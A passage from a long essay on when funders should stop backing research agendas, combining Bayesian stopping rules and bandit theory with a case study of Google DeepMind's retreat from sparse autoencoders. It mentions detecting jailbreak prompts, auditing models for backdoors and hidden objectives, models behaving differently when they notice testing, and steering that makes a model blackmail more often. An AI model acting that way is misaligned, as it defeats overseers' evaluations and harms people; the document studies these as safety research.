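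What other funders do is informative when they have seen the same results. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. If one of them left and the others stayed, the most likely explanation would be a change at the funder that left. Resolution has started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, so if that support ended, an outsider couldn't make this comparison.

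External shocks can also lead funders to judge research. After FTX collapsed, groups that had lost their grants sent urgent requests to other funders, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to raise its bar for funding. If several funders examined a group and declined to replace its FTX money, they had compared it with its competitors, though probably in a hurry. The initial loss of FTX money was not a judgement on the group's work.

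## Can a funder calculate when to stop?

Lakatos's philosophy gives no date for giving up on a research agenda, but a funder can calculate one if it is willing to express its hopes for the agenda as numbers. The simplest calculation needs only four numbers.

Suppose an agenda is either sound or unsound, and the funder initially thinks it is sound with probability *p*. Each year, a sound agenda has probability *h* of reaching a stated milestone, and an unsound one never reaches it. The milestone is worth *V*, and each year of funding costs *c*, measured by what the money would achieve elsewhere. If a group needs £1m a year, and the funder's next-best grant would turn that £1m into £2m of benefit, then *c* is £2m.

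Every empty year is evidence that the agenda is unsound. After *n* of them, Bayes' rule gives the funder's belief that it is sound:

belief = *p*(1 − *h*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *h*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

The numerator is the probability that the agenda is sound but has gone *n* years without success. The denominator adds the probability that it is unsound, in which case it could not have succeeded. The funder should pay for another year as long as belief × *h* × *V* is greater than *c*. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, derive essentially the same rule for an investor backing a research project of unknown merit.

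In this model, the funder needs to look only one year ahead, because belief in the agenda can only fall until the milestone arrives. If next year isn't worth its cost, a longer commitment isn't either, because each further year without the milestone makes the following year worth even less. If next year is worth its cost, the funder can pay for it and decide again twelve months later.

### A fast agenda and a slow one

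Two hypothetical agendas each have a 20 percent chance of being sound, a milestone worth £150m and a cost of £2m a year. If sound, the fast agenda has a 40 percent chance of reaching its milestone each year, and the slow one has a 10 percent chance.

| Empty years so far | Fast: belief | Fast: expected return next year | Slow: belief | Slow: expected return next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | £12.0m | 20.0% | £3.0m |
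| 1 | 13.0% | £7.8m | 18.4% | £2.8m |
| 2 | 8.3% | £5.0m | 16.8% | £2.5m |
| 3 | 5.1% | £3.1m | 15.4% | £2.3m |
| 4 | 3.1% | £1.9m | 14.1% | £2.1m |
| 5 | | | 12.9% | £1.9m |

The funder stops the fast agenda after four years without results, when it puts the chance that the agenda is sound at 3.1 percent, and the slow one after five, at 12.9 percent. So it cuts the slow agenda when that agenda is still about four times as likely to be sound as the fast one was when it was cut. This is reasonable because a year of the slow agenda costs as much as a year of the fast one and, even if the idea is right, has a quarter of the chance of producing a result. But nobody has shown the slow agenda's idea to be wrong, so a second funder shouldn't read the cut as a refutation.

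The result depends heavily on the two agendas costing the same. In Bergemann and Hege's model, the yearly cost rises in proportion to the chance of success, so funding should stop at the same belief for fast and slow projects. If the slow agenda cost £500,000 a year instead of £2m, the funder would stop when its belief that the agenda is sound fell to about 3.3 percent, which would take nineteen years. It would spend at most £9.5m, slightly less than five years would cost at £2m a year. A sound agenda would have an 86 percent chance of reaching its milestone in nineteen years, compared with 41 percent in five. This works only if a smaller group is no slower, which is plausible for two theorists waiting for a more capable model to test, but not for a team whose progress depends on how many experiments it can run.

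Suppose the milestone is useful only if it arrives within four years, perhaps because a laboratory expects to deploy the system by then. A sound fast agenda has an 87 percent chance of succeeding in time, and a sound slow one has a 34 percent chance. The deadline hardly changes what the funder should pay for, since the fifth year of the slow agenda was expected to return only £0.1m more than it cost. The deadline matters more for what the funder concludes afterwards. Four years without the milestone are strong evidence against the fast agenda, but they lower the probability that the slow one is sound only from 20 to 14 percent. If the four years come from the funder's own grant cycle, and the result would be just as useful later, a funder who closes the slow agenda for missing the deadline is treating an expected delay as a failure.

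### How far the date moves when the estimates are wrong

A funder has to estimate these numbers. For *p*, it can ask what share of comparable agendas succeeded, and collect forecasts from researchers who aren't paid to work on this one. The dates in the group's plan give a first estimate of *h*, which the funder can correct by checking how long earlier steps took. *V* is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much the milestone would reduce the risk of a catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be. At least one grantmaker has given up making such estimates.

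The next table shows how many empty years the funder should accept when one estimate changes by a factor of two and the others stay the same.

| Change | Fast agenda | Slow agenda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| *p* = 10% | 3 | don't start |
| *p* = 40% | 6 | 14 |
| *V* = £75m | 3 | don't start |
| *V* = £300m | 6 | 12 |
| *h* halved | 6 | don't start |
| *h* doubled | 2 | 6 |

For the fast agenda, the answer stays between two and six years, so a funder could be quite wrong about all this and still pick a sensible date. For the slow agenda, the same errors move the answer from never starting to waiting fourteen years, so a precise stopping date would be misleading. Underestimating the milestone's value can also cost more than overestimating it. A funder that values the milestone at £150m might stop the slow agenda after five years. If the true value is £300m, it gives up about £6m of expected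 benefit. If the true value is £75m, it loses about £3.5m over those five years.

Errors in *h* also distort how the funder reads the evidence. Applicants have a reason to promise quick results, and a funder who believes them will be generous at first and impatient later. If a group claims that *h* is 40 percent when it is really 10 percent, then after four years without results the funder's belief will be 3.1 percent when it should be 14.1 percent. Giving an honest, slower timetable makes the grant harder to get but helps protect the group from losing its funding too soon.

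A funder that can't estimate *V* can instead calculate how large *V* would have to be to justify another year of funding. After four years without success, another year of the fast agenda is worth paying for only if the milestone is worth more than about £159m. Grantmakers may find it easier to judge whether a result would exceed that threshold than to estimate its value from scratch.

By then the funder has paid for four years of work, but the calculation excludes that money, because treating past spending as a reason to continue is the sunk cost error. The calculation does include any trained staff or working software the money produced, because these make the next year cheaper or success more likely. They count the same no matter who paid for them.

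### Choosing among several agendas

Most funders have more than one agenda to choose from. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. With each pull, the player might win a prize and learns something about that machine, but can't use that pull on another. In the 1970s John Gittins showed how to solve a large class of these problems by giving each option a number, now called its Gittins index. The index is the guaranteed reward that would make the player indifferent between taking the guarantee and trying the option. The player calculates each option's index separately and always chooses the option with the highest index.

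A funder who can support only one group at a time can choose between the two agendas above by comparing their expected returns for the next year, because neither agenda's prospects can improve before it succeeds. The fast agenda starts far ahead. After three years without success, its expected return for the fourth year is still £3.1m, just above the £3.0m expected from the slow agenda's first year, so the funder supports it for a fourth year before switching.

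Looking one step ahead can fail when the funder will use only the best result it finds. Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example in *The Gittins Index*. A player has an open box containing a prize of 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. The first closed box contains 14 with probability one half and is otherwise empty. The second contains 18 with probability one fifth and is otherwise empty. The player can open both but keeps only one prize.

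If the player could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an average result of 11 against 10.6. But a player who can open both should start with the second, which gives an average of 11.4 against 11.3. A player who finds 14 in the first box should stop, because a one-in-five chance of 18 isn't worth the cost of opening the second, and so misses the 18 if it is there. The indices give the right order. The first box has an index of 12, because for a player who already holds 12, half of the possible gain of 2 equals the cost of 1. The second box has an index of 13, so it should be opened first. The loss from looking only one step ahead is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other examples. Similarly, a laboratory that will deploy only one method for monitoring its models may do better to test the long shot first.

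Scully and Terenin call the theorem behind the index "rather fragile". It assumes that the player knows all the probabilities, that the options are independent and that an option doesn't change while nobody is pursuing it. A deadline also makes the problem harder. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) explains that the problem splits into separate indices when future rewards lose value at a constant rate, and that the best strategy is harder to find under other patterns. The paper also shows that, for a broad family of options, the index is higher when the initial estimate rests on less evidence, which may be useful to funders even if they never compute an index. If two agendas look equally good on average, the less explored one is the better choice, because the funder can continue it if the results are good and drop it if they are bad.

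Research agendas are rarely independent. If exactly one of three approaches to a problem will work, and each is equally likely, then ruling out one raises the probability of each of the others from a third to a half. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) builds a model on this idea, with an unlimited supply of projects. In a standard bandit model, the searcher grows steadily more pessimistic and stops after a finite time. In this model, each failure makes the unexplored projects look better, so the search may never end. A funder should be careful about applying this reasoning to AI safety, because there is no guarantee that any of the approaches to a given problem will work. Agendas may also share an assumption, in which case the failure of one can make the others less likely to succeed.

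### Pausing and coming back

Option value is the value of being able to continue or resume funding later. In the simple model, it is zero once the funder has stopped. Nothing about an agenda changes while it is paused, so if another year of work wasn't worth funding in 2026, it won't be in 2028. The option to return has value only if the funder can learn something new from other sources.

Suppose the funder stopped the slow agenda when it saw a 12.9 percent chance that the agenda was sound, and there is a 30 percent chance that within two years a new model will let the group run its experiments four times as fast. If that happens, a sound agenda would have a 40 percent chance of success each year. It would then be worth restarting the work and funding it for up to three more years, with an expected gain of about £9.4m. The option to restart is therefore worth about £2.8m before the funder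 knows whether the speedup will happen.

How much the funder should pay to protect that right depends on how hard restarting would be. If hiring new people and rebuilding the software would cost £3m, keeping a small core of the old group saves that amount in the 30 percent of cases where the work resumes, or £0.9m on average. A core group costing £400,000 a year for two years, or £0.8m in total, is barely worth it. If the knowledge would be lost for good when the group broke up, the same £0.8m would protect the whole £2.8m.

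A funder should count these restart costs because they lie in the future and stopping now may cause them. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, cite earlier work showing that funding interruptions disrupt a laboratory's spending and make it harder to keep skilled staff. Restart costs are easy to confuse with sunk costs because people point to what the group has built when they use either to argue for continued funding.

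### Partial results

The calculation so far assumes that an agenda either reaches its milestone or produces nothing. Most groups produce something in between, such as a theorem that the main proof will need or a method that works on small models. Suppose the slow agenda has produced nothing for five years and could not have produced such a result until now. In the sixth year, it has a 50 percent chance of producing an intermediate result that the funder specified beforehand if it is sound, and a 10 percent chance if it is unsound. If that result arrives without the milestone, the funder's belief that the agenda is sound rises from 13 to about 40 percent. If neither arrives, it falls to about 7 percent.

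The funder now has to look more than one year ahead. Counting only the chance of reaching the milestone, the sixth year is expected to lose about £70,000. But the intermediate result also has a nearly 15 percent chance of appearing that year, in which case the seventh year would be worth about £4m more than it costs. The information alone is therefore worth about £0.6m, so the funder should pay for the sixth year. This is the best argument for extending a grant that no longer seems worthwhile, but it depends entirely on sound and unsound agendas producing intermediate results at different rates. If the group chooses its intermediate results after seeing what it has produced, an unsound agenda will have them as often as a sound one, and the funder will learn nothing from them.

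The people who produce the evidence also want the money to continue. Bergemann and Hege point out that researchers who get bad news may withhold it, either because they are overconfident or because they want to prolong the work. In their model, researchers can spend the money on themselves, and success ends the flow of funds. The prize for success has to repay the investor and outweigh this temptation, and as the outlook gets worse it can't do both, so funding stops too early. If the researchers had only one chance, the investor would have to be twice as confident as the efficient rule requires.

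A foundation doesn't share a prize with its grantees, so there is no reason to expect that exact factor of two. More relevantly, they also compare an investor who can see how the researchers use the money with one who can't. The one who can't see does better overall, because it counts every funded period without success against the project, whatever the researchers did with the money, and is therefore committed to stopping eventually. A grantmaker who knows a group well learns more about its work but may find it harder to keep to a stopping rule.

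### When other funders see the same evidence

If several funders can see a group's results, each has a reason to let another pay for the next year. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a game in which players can test the same kind of uncertain option and learn from one another's results. In the equilibria they study, where each player acts on current beliefs about the option, the players test too little. Applied to research funding, this means an agenda can lose all its support even when another year would be worthwhile for the funders as a group. They could avoid this by agreeing to share the cost.

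Funders with the same beliefs may also stop at different times. In a version of the game by Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), the players differ in what they can earn from a safe alternative. When the difference is large enough for each player to follow a simple cut-off, the one with the better alternative experiments less. Similarly, for the fast agenda above, a funder with a yearly cost of £2m stops after four empty years, but one that could achieve £4m elsewhere stops after three. So if a large foundation leaves and a small one stays, they don't necessarily disagree about the research.

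### Can the terms of a grant steer researchers?

A funder might hope to move a group towards new work by changing the size or length of its grant, rather than ending its funding. Myers and Tham tested this idea by surveying professors at about 150 of the largest American research institutions. They emailed 131,672 people between October 2022 and March 2023 and, after exclusions, analysed 4,175 responses. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2m, and a random length, between two and ten years. They then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

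Sixty-one percent of the professors chose to expand ongoing projects and 33 percent chose to pursue new directions. By the study's estimates, doubling the size of the grant raised the share who would expand existing projects by about 1.8 percentage points and lowered the share who would try something new by about 1.1 points. The second effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The length of the grant had no detectable effect on either choice, but longer grants made professors less concerned with speed and made tenured professors more willing to take risks.

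The researchers suggest that new projects may have high fixed costs, such as finding a postdoc with the right skills, which would make a large sum easier to spend on work already under way. They conclude that realistic changes in grant design, of about 15 to 30 percent, would shift researchers' strategies by only one or two percentage points.

In a second exercise, the professors compared a shorter grant with a longer one, and on average they would give up only about $50,000 to have the money for an extra year. Extending a grant without adding money is therefore weak support for a struggling group.

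The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and 3 percent of professors completed it, though the sample resembled the wider population in institutional funding and publications. AI safety researchers at a nonprofit with one main funder may respond more strongly than professors who can apply elsewhere. Still, a funder who wants a group to leave a stalled agenda shouldn't expect to achieve that with a smaller or shorter grant. The funder will probably have to make the new direction a condition of the grant, or fund other people.

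### Experiments with automated researchers

Allocation rules are hard to test on real funders, who make few decisions and wait years for the results. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, tested some of these rules on AI agents that carry out small research projects. In their system, PrimeScientist, one agent writes and revises research plans, and another carries them out by writing code and running experiments. The plans form a tree, so the system can return to an earlier idea. The two agents share a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

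The allocation rule depends on how much of the budget remains. At the start, a branch whose average score is twice another's is twice as likely to get the next attempt. With half the budget left, it is four times as likely, and with a tenth left, about a thousand times as likely. The system therefore spreads its attempts more widely early, when the results can still guide later attempts, and concentrates on the best branches later. It also drops a plan that scores more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, below the average for the branch it came from.

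Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simpler system that keeps improving a single line of work. On twelve tasks that involved rediscovering published AI findings, PrimeScientist averaged a score of 0.774 with 13 attempts per task, while AutoResearch averaged 0.702 with 27. PrimeScientist scored higher on six tasks, tied on two and scored lower on four. One task accounts for much of the difference, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. On four machine learning competitions, each system beat the other twice. Making fewer attempts doesn't mean PrimeScientist used fewer tokens, since both systems had the same token budget and PrimeScientist used part of it for planning.

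The more useful test for this question changed only the allocation rule. On eight tasks, the adaptive rule averaged 0.598. Always choosing the best-scoring branch gave 0.563, a standard formula for balancing exploration with exploitation gave 0.551, and choosing at random gave 0.546. These are single runs, so some of the gaps may be luck. In a smaller experiment with repeated runs on six tasks, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537 and random choice 0.502, though random choice did better on two of the six. The adaptive rule seems to help slightly.

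A funder's choice differs from these tasks. The system gets a score as soon as an attempt ends, and on the twelve rediscovery tasks the score measures agreement with known findings. No one can score an AI safety agenda this way, because the right answer isn't known. The Gittins index also assumes that a paused option doesn't change. That holds far better for a paused plan in PrimeScientist, which is a text file, than for a research group whose members take other jobs. The pruning rule is also harsher than a funder could justify, because a single poor result can end a plan, and a sound but slow agenda would have many poor results.

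The comparison is closer for a research manager who gives a team two weeks to try an idea on a proxy task and then decides whether to continue. Each attempt takes few resources, scores arrive quickly, and the team can return to an old plan without losing much. The manager still has to decide whether the proxy task is the right one, whereas Yu and colleagues' benchmarks come with a score already defined.

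## Why did Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. These had been its main tool for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the calculations inside it. The team had needed a proxy task to find out whether this line of research was working. It published the experiment along with its reasons and doubts, and other researchers argued with the team in the comments.

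### How sparse autoencoders and probes work

A language model represents each word of its input as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model revises. Researchers can record every number, but they learn little from any single one, because it may rise for several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is a pattern spread over many numbers, and the patterns overlap.

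A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to separate these patterns. Its encoder converts the activations *x* into a far longer list of numbers, the latents, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

where *x̂* is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises every latent that isn't zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The result works like a long dictionary of which only a few entries apply at once. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model has 131,000 latents, of which about 114 are active at a time.

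Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, another language model, or less often a person, labels each latent by looking at the texts that activate it. One latent, for example, responds to mentions of living rooms. If every latent matched a concept used by the model under study, and no concept were missing, a safety researcher could search the list for signs of deception without knowing in advance what form it would take. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described the early hopes in similar terms in an exchange with Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher.

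A linear probe is an older tool that takes less compute than a sparse autoencoder. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The examples must be labelled, and the probe detects only the property the researchers chose. A dense probe uses all the activations. Researchers can also build a probe from one or a few of an autoencoder's latents, which makes it easier to see what the probe relies on.

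### The commitment before the test

In an April 2024 progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Members of the team published two improved designs that year, and in August they released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

DeepMind's researchers could measure whether a new design rebuilt the activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, but not whether the latents were the right concepts, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. The April update described attempts to work around this with small artificial models whose workings researchers already understand. One kind was hard to build in a suitable form, and another was too simple for researchers to learn much from it about language models.

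### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described how the team had looked for evidence elsewhere. The team reasoned that if autoencoders would ever help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be able to do something that other methods couldn't easily do. The team wanted a task they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and that gave autoencoders a good chance of succeeding. Ideally the autoencoders would beat a well-built baseline, but coming close while working in a different way would also count in their favour.

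The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. It took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. It added jailbreaks to some prompts and turned others into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful text. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training data. They came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

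The team didn't expect sparse autoencoders to beat dense probes on familiar prompts, since a dense probe learns directly from the labels. But it thought probes using only a few latents might do better on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental differences between the two groups of prompts. A probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, which still apply when the jailbreak changes.

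The dense probe generalized better instead. The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

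The team also trained dense probes on the rebuilt activations to find out whether the autoencoders were losing information. These probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoders had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The team worried that the comparison was unfair, because the Gemma Scope autoencoders had learned from ordinary text rather than conversations. It trained new autoencoders on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones by continuing their training on that data. Both approaches helped about equally. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the latent-based probes and the dense ones, although the loss from rebuilding fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant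 difference.

This was a clear loss for autoencoders, but its size is open to interpretation. Smith and colleagues describe it more mildly in their detailed results than in their summary. They write that five or more latents largely closed the gap, though a small gap usually remained, and that the best single latent after fine-tuning sometimes came close on unfamiliar prompts. They had described their standard for success in words, without a number for "close", so a manager who wanted to continue could have called the result a near miss.

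The autoencoders had also helped the team prepare the test. When the team checked which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar differences from the data, which probably also helped the dense probe, the method the autoencoders were being compared with.

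### Why one failed test was not enough

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. The autoencoders might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which better training could fix. Or latents might represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. The test couldn't show how much of the problem was fixable. But by then researchers had tried autoencoders on other tasks, with similar results.

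Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging grammar. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods would help a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. With plenty of data, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the tasks and do slightly worse overall than without them. The researchers expected autoencoders to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, but found no meaningful improvement in those cases either.

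Autoencoder probes beat the baselines on only 2.2 percent of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, the share rose to 19.6 percent when the probes combined information from the whole prompt instead of using only its last token, but fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines did the same. An earlier, more favourable result from Anthropic may have depended on a similarly weak baseline.

The latent for living rooms shows how a sensible label can mislead. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it had captured the English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

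Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. For a research manager, this may be the most direct sign that the agenda had stalled, because over a year of work on better designs had produced no clear improvement on a practical task.

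In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They found latents that were active on biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and forced them to a negative value whenever they activated. Setting them to zero had no effect. Changing a single latent could turn a correct answer into a wrong one with little damage elsewhere. Removing several topics at once required changing more latents, and the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing method that retrains part of the model. The autoencoder method did more damage than the existing one on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but disturbed the model's predictions of ordinary text less.

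*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering, which means altering a model's activations while it writes so that its text includes a chosen concept. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while autoencoders scored 0.165. A very simple method, which takes the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, also beat autoencoders, with a score of 0.239.

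The same simple method recognised concepts with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for autoencoders. The autoencoders' score rose to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best latent instead of relying on the latents' existing labels, so most of the failure at recognition came from those labels. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

Other evidence undermined trust in automatic labels. To score a label, researchers have a language model use it to predict how strongly the latent will respond to new texts, then compare the predictions with its actual responses. Heap and colleagues scored labels this way for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), reports that in several settings the average scores were similar to those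 for trained networks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Smith and colleagues pointed out that if the average counts all latents equally, an autoencoder could also score well by having many latents for particular word pairs, even if a few unreadable latents contributed most of its output.

### Adding up the evidence

Several modest failures can justify a decision that a single one can't, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that autoencoders will transform interpretability. Even if they will, they lose half of all comparisons with baselines because many tasks don't suit them, while if they won't, they lose 90 percent. The manager's estimate then falls to 36 percent after one loss and to 9 percent after four independent losses.

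The four studies were not fully independent. Conmy worked on both the unlearning paper and the DeepMind post, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. All four also used Gemma Scope for at least some of their experiments, so a flaw in that collection could have affected all of them. If all four had failed for the same reason, they would count as a single loss and the manager's belief would stay at 36 percent. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this worry by repeating their main tests on a Llama model with different autoencoders. The shared authors also had little reason to want autoencoders to fail, since Rajamanoharan had led the work on both of the team's improved designs.

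The small number of successes also influenced the team. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. The few clear wins came from narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns used in programming. In the comments, Nanda attributed his change of mind to the failed practical tests, the growing list of technical flaws, and his sense that most of the successes were contrived or limited to exploration.

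### What the team did and did not conclude

The team moved towards comparing versions of a model before and after further training, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It planned to keep using autoencoders, especially to explore puzzling behaviour, and did not say that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It admitted that it was very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

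Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. They thought the large investment made most sense if autoencoders might transform the rest of interpretability. A tool that sometimes helps find errors in a dataset is still worth having, but it justifies a smaller budget.

The team said it might return to the research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. One of these is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive in cases that a more specific latent already covers. Matryoshka autoencoders, a fairly small change to the training method, had already reduced absorption substantially, and the team called this an optimistic sign. The team set no date or target score for returning, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has met its conditions.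 But returning would take fairly little work, because the existing autoencoders are public and other groups have continued to improve them. In December 2025, the team changed its approach to interpretability more broadly.

### Did the experiment test autoencoders at all?

Marks thought the probing experiment was worth doing, but he thought the team had misread it. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, probes using a few of its latents might not generalise better than dense probes. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts.

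Smith and colleagues had conceded part of this in the post, saying they were no longer confident that even an ideal autoencoder should beat the dense probe. Lakatos complained that doubting a prediction only after it fails can protect a theory, but the team still counted the failure against its own tool. Nanda replied to Marks that autoencoders should help with tasks people care about, including detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the dense probe's, but he took a large gap to mean that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

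A research manager needs to know who is right to decide where staff should go next. Marks said that if autoencoders rebuild activations poorly, that is a reason to try a different interpretability method. But if a method from outside interpretability does the job better, he said, interpretability as a whole is less necessary, and moving people to another interpretability project doesn't solve the problem. He counted linear probes as an outside method when people use them only as classifiers. Conmy answered that he had already become less optimistic about interpretability in general and was mostly doing other work.

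Marks preferred tests in which people can't collect data that isolate the thing they want to remove. In earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, using gender as a shortcut, and removed its gender-related latents without any examples labelled for gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems. Another commenter suggested using latents to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test if the model represents harm slightly differently from the way the people who labelled the data defined it.

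### What has happened since

Research on sparse autoencoders continued, including at Google DeepMind, which published a technical paper on Gemma Scope 2 (cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Other groups kept trying to improve how autoencoders are trained, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies in language processing alone.

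The best reply to the steering results is *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026). They relabelled latents using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a latent "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each latent. With these changes, autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, but prompting was still better.

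This supports the view that bad labels had made autoencoders look worse than they were. But Jørgensen and Hansen filtered out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled concepts from a much larger list. The new result therefore shows that some latents steer well, but doesn't establish that a typical one does. The method also needs labelled data, which removes much of the advantage of using autoencoders to find concepts without labels.

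Results on other tasks are mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, the average-difference method scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on autoencoder latents. They caution that the two versions used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole difference. For unlearning, some newer systems intervene only when a prompt concerns the forbidden topic, and others use latents to guide permanent changes to the model. These systems avoid some of the damage that Farrell and colleagues found, but the studies use data and tests too different to show how much of the improvement comes from the autoencoder.

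The survey's practical advice is close to the DeepMind team's conclusion. People who know what they want to detect should start with a well-tuned supervised probe, and people who want to control a model's output should try direct steering before training an autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues see a stronger case for autoencoders when people want to discover something new or use the same set of latents for many questions.

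Audits fit that description, because an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model. Smith and colleagues listed auditing among the possible uses in 2025. Antoun and colleagues (2026) have since used autoencoders to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) is also about auditing. But baselines matter here too. Marks had helped run an exercise in which investigators looked for a hidden objective in a model. Autoencoders at first seemed to be among the best tools for it, but searching text by meaning, without looking inside the model, turned out to be a good alternative.

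## Can short-term tests show whether a long-term agenda is progressing?

In December 2025, nine months after cutting back on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the larger goal behind them, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. That would have meant working out every calculation between a model's input and output. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why it now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI systems and judges its progress by proxy tasks it can run today.

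The team thought its old measure of progress, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, had slowed it down. Nobody knew how small that error had to be, or what reducing it would make possible. Looking back, the team felt that in the first six months after the Anthropic paper that prompted the work, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could do what it hoped. It learned far more from practical tasks. If the same is true elsewhere, funders may be able to use such tasks to tell whether a ten-year agenda is progressing before the ten years are over.

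### Stepping stones and two-week limits

The team recommends starting a project from a reason to think the work could help advanced AI go well. The researchers then choose a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. Since the goal concerns future models, the researchers also need a proxy task, such as suppressing this behaviour in one current model. They check the proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them more confident that they had moved towards the goal.

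A proxy task can be as small as predicting the effect of a specific change to a model. The team requires only that the evidence not rest entirely on interpretability's own concepts. For instance, finding a latent that seems to represent "being tested" is weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector built from test-like prompts makes a model blackmail people more often.

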